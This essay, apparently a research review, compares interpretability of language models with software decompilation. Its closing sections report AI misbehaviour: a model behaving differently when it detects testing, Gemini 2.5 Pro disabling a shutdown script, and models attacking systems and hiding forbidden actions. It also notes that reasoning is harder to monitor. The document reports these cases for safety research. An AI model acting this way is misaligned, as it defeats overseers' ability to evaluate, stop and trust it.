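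This evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known short solution, so we can learn little from it about tasks such as recognising sarcasm, for which nobody has a short program. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the most readable transformers so far, but warns that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". An unreadable account of a network may therefore be accurate, whereas unreadable output from a decompiler usually means that the decompiler has failed.

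### Training compared with compilation

SAILR works by undoing a known list of compiler optimisations. Training has no such list. In its simplest form, it repeats one rule:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of text, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rule is the same whether the network is learning to close brackets or to name capital cities, and each step can change nearly every weight a little.

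Even a complete record of the training steps wouldn't lead back to source code. A compiler optimisation preserves what the program does, so undoing it gives another version of the same program. But each training step is meant to change what the network does, and undoing all of them would give the random weights it started with.

Researchers can still use what they know about training to narrow the search. If networks that handle longer inputs tend to implement short programs, a decompiler can try short programs first. A neuron's training history can also explain an odd combination of meanings, as with Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron.

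Researchers can see such histories in checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models on children's stories and released a checkpoint of each at every tenth of its training. They used the same data, data order and random seed for all 35 and varied only the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons active at once, so researchers can study the effects of those two settings.

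Researchers also need a way to analyse many checkpoints without much compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into simpler parts. One version of their method needs only the weights, so it could run at every training step, though they haven't tried this yet. Analysing an early checkpoint can also mislead researchers about the later network. Huang and colleagues' copying network used different programs at two points in training, although it did the task almost perfectly at both.

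Korznikov and colleagues came closer to isolating a single compiler step. They took a model whose MLP layers have 8,192 neurons, with only eight active at a time, and trained a dense layer to imitate one of those layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Because both the original and the compressed layer are known, the experiment shows how superposition can arise from compression. But an ordinary network doesn't start with a sparse layer that training then compresses, so its neurons may become mixed in some other way.

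The sparse model can also be used to test feature-finding methods, because the directions its neurons write are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. They compared the directions each method found with the neurons' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. Neither recovered the original directions exactly, even with settings that nobody would know for an ordinary model.

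### Exact instructions and small errors

When `dcc` replaced seven instructions with `si = di % 10`, the new line did exactly what they had done. A decompiler can make thousands of such replacements without losing accuracy, but interpretability researchers usually replace parts of a network with approximations, and the errors can add up.

Suppose an explanation has 100 steps, each of which is right on 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

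$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To be right 99% of the time overall, each step would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

The 37% figure assumes that the 100 steps fail independently, which is often a bad assumption. The explanation as a whole is right 99% of the time if all the steps fail on the same 1% of inputs, but never entirely right if each step fails on a different 1%. Text in a rare language might cause many steps to fail together, which would raise the overall figure above 37%. Later parts of a network can also offset an early error, as in self-repair. But an early error may instead give later steps inputs unlike any they were tested on, and make them fail more often.

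Yan and colleagues measured how errors build up in GPT-2 small. They approximated each weight matrix $W$ as a product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Replacing a single matrix in GPT-2 reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP layers gave a loss of 3.90. Training the remaining values together, with the zeros kept fixed, brought the loss down to 3.44, so much of the accumulated error was avoidable. But matrices trained together can compensate for each other and may no longer match the originals one by one, so the lower loss doesn't show that the replacement works the way GPT-2 does.

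Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used the weight decomposition method VPD on all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of about 10,000 pieces mattered at each position. The loss depended on what happened to the others:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
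| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million units scored 10% on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's figures are for a decomposition of the whole network, though the models are too different for a precise comparison.

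Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps. Pieces that do little harm in random combinations can therefore ruin the output in carefully chosen ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't treat this result as a simple failure, because they don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack.

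### Programs made of heuristics

A network may also reach its answers by adding up many weak pieces of evidence. If $h_i(x, y)$ is how strongly rule of thumb $i$ supports answer $y$ to input $x$, the total score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x, y)$$

This is already a program, but it may not be useful. It works well for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, which is the number ending in 5 closest to a rough estimate of 92. The rule for the last digit can be a table with one entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits. Anyone can follow this program, although a programmer wouldn't add two numbers this way.

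The same form is much less helpful with hundreds of thousands of terms, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs that many neurons on each token. A full list would be hardly easier to read than the weights. But a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues controlled subject-verb agreement with about 100, so a short list for each task may be realistic.

An engineer could use such a list to find which rules pushed the model toward a wrong answer and weaken them. Guaranteeing that the model never gives a certain answer would be harder, because rules that had no effect in one case might outweigh the others in the next.

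### Knowledge stored as data

Even a perfect decompilation of a language model might consist mostly of tables. A program can't work out which sport Michael Jordan played or what the capital of Denmark is from a general rule, so it has to store those facts to answer questions about them. Compiled programs contain data too, and a decompiler can reasonably leave a spell-checker's word list as a list. But a language model has learned far more facts than most programs contain, and it stores them in the same matrices that carry out its procedures.

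Writing a model's knowledge in a readable form can make it longer. Elhage and colleagues' transformer with no layers is equivalent to a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, roughly 20 times the number of parameters in GPT-2 small.

A long table isn't necessarily a problem if the procedure that consults it is short, because a reader can check the procedure and search the table for particular entries. This is easier when the model is built with the two separate. Gao and colleagues gave their models a dense table of how often one token follows another, so that the rest of the network wouldn't have to memorise these frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, all with the same simple meaning. For an existing model, someone would first have to work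 out which parts are procedures and which are stored facts.

An interpretability method can also create tables that the network doesn't contain. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a large enough transcoder could memorise the data by giving every training example its own unit. They tested for this by giving each method more capacity. The number of units that transcoders used grew roughly in line with their size, while VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces across an eightfold range of capacity. This stable count is evidence that VPD's pieces aren't a growing list of examples, though it doesn't prove that they are the right pieces.

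### Access to the network

Researchers who have a network's weights can read and change every activation. A debugger offers something similar for a running program, but malware can detect a debugger and behave differently. Changing a value is also more likely to break a program than a network. Halving a memory address will probably crash the program, while a network usually still produces sensible text after one activation is halved.

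A binary has no close counterpart to gradients, which attribution patching uses to score every edge at once. In `max`, no small change turns `jg` into another instruction. Gradients also make it possible to train gates, sparse autoencoders and alignment maps.

Researchers can edit a model's weights directly. Yan and colleagues used one unit from their decomposition to change a matrix in GPT-2 small, making the model favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The gap between the two words' scores moved by 0.216 in favour of "down", and predictions on seven unrelated prompts hardly changed. For a similar effect on the target, this edit did less damage elsewhere than one based on a random unit or a common fine-tuning method. An edit that used the prompt's own activations did better still. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of their small model that predicts words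 for emotions.

The largest advantage over decompilation may be that AI developers can train a network to be easier to read. A malware analyst can't ask the author to recompile without optimisation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of the weights to zero while training GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections.

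They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still did well enough when all other nodes were replaced with their average values. Each node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes, which makes it much smaller than an attention head. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones.

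The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. Written as a program, it does roughly this:

```text
is_quote = positive at either kind of opening quotation mark
kind     = positive for double, negative for single
answer   = aggregate(kind, attending to positions where is_quote is high)
```

An MLP layer computes the first two values, and an attention head copies `kind` to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without starting from a task.

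Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full model and dense models of similar ability did fail in this way. Huang and colleagues' bracket program avoids the problem by dividing the average by the start-of-text marker's share of the tokens.

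The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and a researcher needed about a day to explain each one.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered zeros make them less efficient. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes the need to train a new model as a downside of the approach, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

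For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and capability. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

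### Tests of the sparse circuits

A small circuit in a sparse model can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found that the circuits were usually smaller than in a dense model, as expected. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" at a similar loss.

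Drori then pruned a model for a version of the indirect-object task in which the right answer was "him" or "her", depending on the first of two names. In the training prompts, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. These circuits relied on a shortcut that can't account for the full model's answers.

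Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault, not necessarily sparse training. Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted". To test a description, they restored the weight only in the places the function identified, and then only in all the other places. If the description is good, the first restoration should recover most of the lost performance and the second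 should recover little.

In an OpenAI sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers had a description that reliably passed testing on new text. The figure was 9.6% for one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no short description of when they matter, let alone what they do.

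### Cheaper ways to make networks readable

Korznikov and colleagues limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Given a short description of a neuron in their main model, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. They also looked for the neurons behind single predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to account for the prediction, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains only one prompt, so it's closer to a trace of one run than to a program.

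They fitted the loss of all 35 models with a simple formula:

$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

$M$ is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, a model can use eight active neurons instead of 64 without a higher loss if its MLP layers are about 2.3 times wider. That is a modest increase, but the models have only five layers and were trained on simple stories, so the formula may not hold for general-purpose models.

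For existing models, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

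Yan and colleagues' decomposition may require less training than making a model sparse from the start. After its joint training, the sparse version of GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens and the other model used 2.9 billion, though the first figure excludes the training of GPT-2 itself. Both models kept about a third as many nonzero weights as the original GPT-2 has in the decomposed matrices, whereas only one in 1,000 weights is nonzero in OpenAI's sparsest models.

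## Known routines, layered views and partial answers

Working out one circuit in OpenAI's sparse models takes a day, and at that pace nobody would get through a whole language model. Reverse engineers would have the same trouble if they read binaries from start to finish, since a binary can run to hundreds of megabytes. Instead, their tools label the code that somebody has identified before, and analysts choose a small part of the rest to read closely.

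### Naming library code

The programmer wrote only one of the 23 procedures in Cifuentes and Gough's compiled "hello world" program. The disassembler IDA labels the rest with FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology), which compares functions in the binary with signatures of known library functions. The signature of a very short function might look like this:

```text
55 48 89 E5 E8 ?? ?? ?? ?? 5D C3
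```

The byte `E8` starts a call instruction, and the next four bytes hold the distance to the function it calls. That distance differs from program to program, so the signature allows any value in those four bytes but requires all the others to match. FLIRT compares up to the first 32 bytes of each function this way, then uses a checksum of later bytes to separate functions that begin alike.

A match with a library function such as `strlen` supplies its name and its known types, which help with type recovery. But a different compiler version can change the bytes and prevent a match.

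### Idioms and inlined functions

Compilers also have characteristic ways of writing ordinary operations. Division is slow, so to divide an unsigned 32-bit number $x$ by 10, a compiler typically multiplies by a constant and shifts the result 35 bits to the right:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x}{10} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{3435973837\,x}{2^{35}} \right\rfloor$$

The constant is $2^{35}/10$, rounded up. The rounding makes the fraction on the right too large by $x/(5 \cdot 2^{35})$, which is less than $1/40$ for any 32-bit number. The fractional part of $x/10$ is at most $9/10$, so the error never pushes the result up to the next whole number.

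Few readers of decompiled code would guess that the constant 3435973837 means "divide by 10". PIdARCI, a tool from 2021, matches instruction sequences against patterns for such idioms and annotates them or restores the original operation. The divisor can be computed from the constant, since $2^{35}/3435973837$ is just under 10.

Inlined functions are harder to recognise. The compiler copies the function's body into its caller and often optimises the copy together with the surrounding code. A byte signature then has no function start to match from, and the bytes may have changed, so a tool has to look for the computation instead. For example, an inlined `strlen` in its simplest form reads one byte after another until it finds a zero, whichever registers it uses.

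*ideco* (Lerner, 2025) is a framework that lets analysts write their own patterns. Each is a rule with one template for the code to find and another for the text to print in its place, and ideco applies the rules until nothing more matches. Lerner's main example is a 10-line Swift function that takes up 152 lines in Binary Ninja's output and 134 in Ghidra's. With suitable rules, ideco reduces it to 14 lines.

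The average gain was much smaller. A few general rules shortened decompiled functions by 9.5% for Swift and 5.2% for C++, so most of the reduction in the main example probably came from rules specific to its constructs. The same rules shortened Rust code by 8.8% and Go code by 7.1%, although Lerner hadn't written them for those languages.

### Induction heads as a known routine

Olah's table of counterparts has no row for library routines, but the induction head would be an obvious entry. An induction head continues a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

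Researchers can't recognise an induction head by comparing weights the way FLIRT compares bytes. Two networks trained from different random seeds have different weights throughout, even if they learn the same routine. The signature has to describe behaviour instead. A standard test gives the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row. Position $n+i$ then holds the same token as position $i$, so an induction head there should attend to position $i+1$. Its score is the average attention it pays to the right place:

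$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention pattern, and a perfect induction head scores 1. The test needs only one run of the model and no knowledge of how its other parts work, so it's about as convenient as FLIRT. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside the indirect-object circuit, where they help detect the second "John", much as a program calls a library routine for part of a larger job.

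A high score is still weaker evidence than a FLIRT match. Identical machine code does the same thing on every input, but a head that behaves like an induction head on random tokens may do something else on ordinary prose. The score also doesn't show what later layers do with the head's output.

There is less evidence about larger routines. GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to identify indirect objects differently, so a signature made from GPT-2's circuit might not match anything in Pythia. Sun and Toneva's similarity score measures how alike candidate circuits are, but it can't be used to find them in an unfamiliar model.

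Huang and colleagues' library of simple matrices works more like PIdARCI, because it recognises operations from the weights. But it failed to match most of the operations in their published programs, and all of those programs came from small networks.

Nanda, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a way to build signatures for behaviours that nobody has yet explained:

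1. Choose a behaviour of the real model.
2. Train the simplest toy model that reproduces it.
3. Work out how the toy model does it.
4. Reduce the mechanism to a few recognisable patterns.
5. Scan the real model for those patterns.

Nanda would treat a match only as informal evidence. The plan could fail if the toy model learns a different mechanism from the real one, as the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia shows.

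### Edits that carry through

In Ghidra, an analyst can see decompiled code and machine instructions side by side, and selecting a line in one highlights the matching part of the other. This makes it easy to check a suspicious line. The analyst can also correct the output. In the linked-list function that Ghidra misread as an array of pointers, someone could define a record type with a field called `next` in the sixth slot, rename the variable and give it the new type:

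```c
local_18 = (void **)local_18[5];    /* before */
node = node->next;                  /* after  */
```

Ghidra then repeats its analysis with the new type fixed, so the types of other variables that receive the pointer can change too. If the variable is a parameter, the correction also reaches the functions that call this one.

Lerner wants analysts to be able to store in the code more of what they now keep in their heads or in separate notes. Some compilers return a small record in two registers, and decompilers show it as two unrelated variables. An analyst who notices this can't tell the decompiler that the two variables belong together. One of ideco's rules joins them into a single value with a new type, then looks for later copies of that type.

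Interactive tools for neural networks offer several views but little of this editing. Anthropic's software for attribution graphs lets researchers look up the texts that activate a feature, label the feature, group it with others and test what happens when they change its strength. The J-lens gives another view by translating activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages measurements from many token positions, some of them very noisy. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each cluster and learns how to weight the clusters, mostly by discarding those that give poor results. Anyone can try it on an open model in a demo on the website Neuronpedia.

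When a researcher relabels a feature in these tools, for example from "Texas" to "US states", the features it feeds into keep their old labels because no rule determines what the new ones should be. A decompiler can pass a type through a copy instruction because that instruction means the same thing everywhere. But the connection between two features is only a number, and a large positive number is compatible with many pairs of meanings.

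D-RASP comes closer. Its matrices are readable when the variables they connect have labels. If someone works out what each output of an MLP operation stands for, those labels also apply to the rows or columns of every matrix that takes those outputs as input. A tool could copy those labels across automatically, but only for networks small enough to translate.

### Reading only what matters

Manual reverse engineering is practical partly because software does much of the analysis first. When someone opens a binary in IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, the tool finds the functions, builds the graphs, matches library code and propagates types. This can take hours for a large binary and draws on decades of engineering. The analyst then starts from something close to C. Interpretability researchers have automated parts of the equivalent work, such as circuit search and neuron descriptions, but no tool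 yet combines them into a first-draft description of a whole model.

Even with this help, experts seldom decompile everything. Nanda's notes record a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, who considers it a waste of time to try. Yona starts by running the program on many inputs to see what it does, then makes educated guesses about how it works and looks for inputs that would distinguish between them. Beginners tend to follow every value from place to place, while experts ask what a block of code is for and examine the details only once they have found the part that matters.

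They often find it through a motif, a pattern that is rare except in one kind of code. Yona's example is a program that opens compressed images. Decompression involves a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is unusual elsewhere. Suppose that one function in 500 decompresses images, that heavy floating-point arithmetic is 40 times as common in those functions as in others, and that calls from image-handling code are 25 times as common. If the two clues are independent, the odds for a function with both are

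$$\frac{1}{499} \times 40 \times 25 \approx 2$$

so decompression is about twice as likely as anything else. Neither clue would have been convincing alone, and the analyst has hardly read any code.

Another method works backwards from a visible effect. To find the code that checks a serial number, an analyst can set the program to pause wherever it creates a pop-up window, enter a wrong number and see where it pauses. The analyst can then use the list of functions running at that moment to trace back to the check. Wang and colleagues similarly began at GPT-2's output and worked back towards the input.

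Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers usually try to recover the whole source code, and was surprised to learn how rarely they do. But their shortcuts may not transfer well to neural networks. As Yona's example shows, software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, whereas a network's representations are among the hardest things to find. Nanda also thought that interpretability researchers were still building intuition through detailed work, a stage that expert reverse engineers have already completed.

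Partial reading also suits some questions better than others. An analyst looking for a security flaw can stop after finding one, but someone who has to show that a program contains no back door can't skip code just because it looks uninteresting.

### Analysts and tools they don't fully trust

A readable summary saves time only if analysts are willing to use it. Zou and colleagues cite a study in which 11 of 16 reverse engineers paid less attention to decompiler output because they considered it error-prone and feared it would mislead them. The sample was small, but their caution was reasonable. A decompiler has to guess missing information, and Zou and colleagues point out that its output may be wrong whether it applies its rules or leaves some out. A compiler, by contrast, should produce a correct program whichever optimisations a developer turns on.

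Language models add another layer that an analyst may or may not trust. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. The most common use was summarising functions (64%), while only 17% used them to look for security flaws. About a quarter found them highly advantageous, 68% occasionally beneficial and 7% unhelpful.

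The researchers then watched 24 novices and 24 experts work on two binaries modelled on hacking competition puzzles. Everyone attempted both in IDA Pro, with a language model available for one, chosen at random. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain their solutions in writing. In about 110 hours, they used the language model 1,517 times.

With a language model, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts, who gained little. Participants assessed functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster. They also recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types, but these were usually unhelpful. False statements from the language model sometimes harmed the experts' work, particularly when they were looking for security flaws. Its answers were also worse on large or unfamiliar code.

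A language model therefore helped most with routines that many people have written and described before, which signatures also handle well. It doesn't need identical bytes to recognize a routine, as FLIRT does, but its answers aren't backed by an exact match. Basque and colleagues recommend using it as a quick first filter and not relying on it too heavily. Their study covered only two programs, and they recruited participants mainly through personal and professional contacts. It also ran in 2024 and 2025, before today's much stronger models.

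No comparable experiment shows whether circuits or feature labels help people understand a neural network faster. Such an experiment would test their value more directly than measuring their size or faithfulness does.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. They were disappointed by how far the more ambitious work had got, including their own. They list several obstacles:

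- Networks appear to store features in superposition, sometimes across several layers.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- Sparse autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes the algorithm to be recovered much more complicated.
- Networks designed to be readable still look too expensive for the most capable models.

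Their main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it could tell when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team derived a direction for this awareness by comparing activations on one pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The method didn't require understanding how the rest of the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

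Nanda and colleagues also think they misjudged their own progress. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, but couldn't say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from a practical test, which mostly contradicted their expectation that classifiers built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data. Decompiler researchers made a similar mistake when they judged their progress by counting `goto` statements.

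Sometimes the team doesn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Like Yona, they started with the program's visible behaviour and stopped when they had an answer.

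Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. Researchers need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

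Lindsey's other main reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes the Gemini investigation look harder to repeat. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues recommended reading a model's reasoning as an easy first step. If that step becomes less informative, researchers will need to look at activations more often, even when they want only a partial answer.

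### The case for the complete programme

Neither team calls full reverse engineering worthless. Nanda and colleagues describe it as one bet among several and say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. But they want to judge it, like everything else, by whether it helps with useful tasks.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects to that standard, arguing that major discoveries often come from curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The history of decompilers offers some support for both views. Analysts benefit from thousands of small rules that recognise familiar code, but control-flow graphs and static single assignment form were general ideas that proved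 useful for many tasks.

The work may also be easier than it looked in 2025. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run many experiments directly on a network's neurons and circuits. The dispute over neurons isn't settled, but if Cammarata is even partly right, the first obstacle on DeepMind's list, superposition, is smaller than the team thought.

A stronger argument concerns problems that nobody has noticed, since a targeted investigation has to start from something already noticed, such as a suspicious action or a surprising test result. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues originally hoped interpretability would also help people anticipate the safety problems of models that don't exist yet. Anticipating such problems, like searching for a back door, requires some coverage of the parts that seem unremarkable. Nanda and colleagues' approach leaves room for open-ended exploration,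 and they still value sparse autoencoders for finding things that nobody was looking for, but exploration can't show that there is nothing else to find.

Partial work also depends on earlier, more complete work. FLIRT can recognise `strlen` because somebody had the library and knew the name of each function in it. Nobody has such a library for neural networks. Researchers could test for induction heads in new models only after others had worked out in detail how these heads work in small ones. If everyone turned to urgent questions about the newest models, the stock of known routines would stop growing, and later investigations would have fewer routines to look for than they otherwise would.
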